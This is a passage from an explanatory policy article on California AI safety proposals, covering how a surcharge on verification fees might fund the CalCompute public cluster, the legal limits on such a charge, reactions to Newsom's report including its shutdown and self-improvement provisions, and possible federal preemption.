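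At $1.80 an hour each, $400,000 would rent 25 H100s for a year, or 1,000 of them for about nine days. Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group would have needed all its GPUs for four and a half months to supply the same 222,000 or so chip-hours. If METR used the model mainly to read through what the agents had done, a public cluster running an open-weight model might have done much of the same work, and METR would then have needed OpenAI's records but not its money.

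A public cluster could not have run OpenAI's models, however, because OpenAI keeps the weights private. Evaluators who work inside a company's lab would probably test its closed models on the company's machines. CalCompute would be more useful to outsiders who test open-weight models, develop new testing methods or check the evaluators' results. Giving those outsiders access to closed models would take a separate rule.

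#### What a surcharge could raise

A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to verification organizations would fund CalCompute. Its revenue would depend on a rate that nobody has set and a market that barely exists. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, developers would need to pay $25 million in fees to cover the $2.5 million that GovOps once estimated for planning CalCompute. Funding a machine like Empire AI's $40 million Beta would require $400 million in fees, and funding a cluster on the scale of Empire AI's original $400 million budget would require $4 billion.

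On those terms, a $400,000 evaluation would raise $40,000, enough to rent two or three H100s for a year. The METR investigation might have raised nothing, because METR has generally not charged AI companies for its evaluations and OpenAI's contribution came as credits. A well-drafted law would have to put a dollar value on free computing. Otherwise companies could avoid the surcharge by paying testers in credits, and the testers would be as dependent on the companies as before.

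A surcharge on verification would also make it more expensive, which gives companies a reason to do less of it. They could look for shorter and cheaper evaluations if the law required testing, and some would skip testing if it stayed voluntary, as it is under SB 813. A charge on revenue or chips would avoid this problem but meet more resistance.

The charge might also count as a tax. Under Proposition 26, which California voters approved in 2010, most compulsory state charges are taxes and need the votes of two thirds of each house, a margin SB 1047 did not reach in the Assembly. A charge that covers the reasonable cost of regulating those who pay it is exempt. The state would find it easier to defend the surcharge as a regulatory fee if the cluster tested the payers' models than if it served startups and community groups, which looks more like an ordinary public service.

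None of this would produce money soon. Developers can't pay fees to certified organizations until GovOps certifies some, and it has until 2028 to do so. The legislature would also have to direct the proceeds to CalCompute.

#### A different bargain

SB 1047 did not require the companies with safety duties to fund CalCompute, which taxpayers or donors would have paid for. A surcharge would require those companies to pay. Unlike donors, they could not withhold money because they disliked what a researcher had found using the cluster.

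The safety rules and CalCompute would also depend on each other for the first time. More testing would raise more money to improve the cluster, which would let more people check the testing. Newsom or his successor could still sign a safety law and leave CalCompute unfunded, as Newsom did in 2025, but people who want strict testing would have a practical reason to want the cluster built.

Users other than safety testers could get less access. Romo, the volunteer consortium's director, supports the recommendations on transparency and independent testing, but he told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He said that people also need some sense of control over the private companies at the frontier of AI, and described helplessness among the researchers, nonprofit workers, students and business owners he had spoken to. A student with a small project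 or a clinic with sensitive records would gain little from a cluster that safety testers had booked for months. The legislature could reserve a share of the machines for these users, but it would need other money for that share if the surcharge could lawfully pay only for oversight.

### Supporters, doubts and the next governor

The day after the release, the governor's office published a collection of reactions, all favorable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had expected the kill switch to be "silly" but found the advice on emergency shutdowns useful. He welcomed the limits on self-improving AI but said the incident rules would depend heavily on their exact wording. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, praised the proposals to put evaluators inside the labs and to let the state require corrective action. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session.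 Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of verification organizations, which his group has an interest in promoting.

Anthropic said it was encouraged to see the report move the discussion of independent evaluation forward. The statement came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead Newsom's earlier expert group. He did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap.

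Becerra has moved toward Newsom's position. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. In that statement he did not mention CalCompute, which he had supported funding during his campaign, or the cap on self-improving AI.

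Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development, and McNerney has proposed a separate one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Neither proposal, as described there, includes CalCompute. Newsom also plans another executive order for the week of 7 December, so that agencies can start preparing for laws the legislature has not yet passed. A bill usually takes effect the following January unless it has an urgency clause, which can let it take effect at once but also requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

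### What Washington could override

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a power called preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or bar them from going further (a ceiling). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

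When Li's group published its report in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the president's spending bill, Government Technology reported at the time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Moses expects any binding safety requirement in California to face this kind of challenge.

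Bills now in Congress are more favorable to the states. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim and colleagues. Three other members have announced a SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues think quick federal legislation is unlikely but possible, and that the states may be the best hope for fast action.

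A federal ban on state AI rules would probably not affect California's right to run CalCompute, because owning computers and lending them to researchers does not regulate anyone. But if Congress or a court blocked mandatory testing, developers would pay less in fees to verification organizations, and the surcharge would raise less money for CalCompute. Paying for the cluster from the General Fund would avoid this problem.
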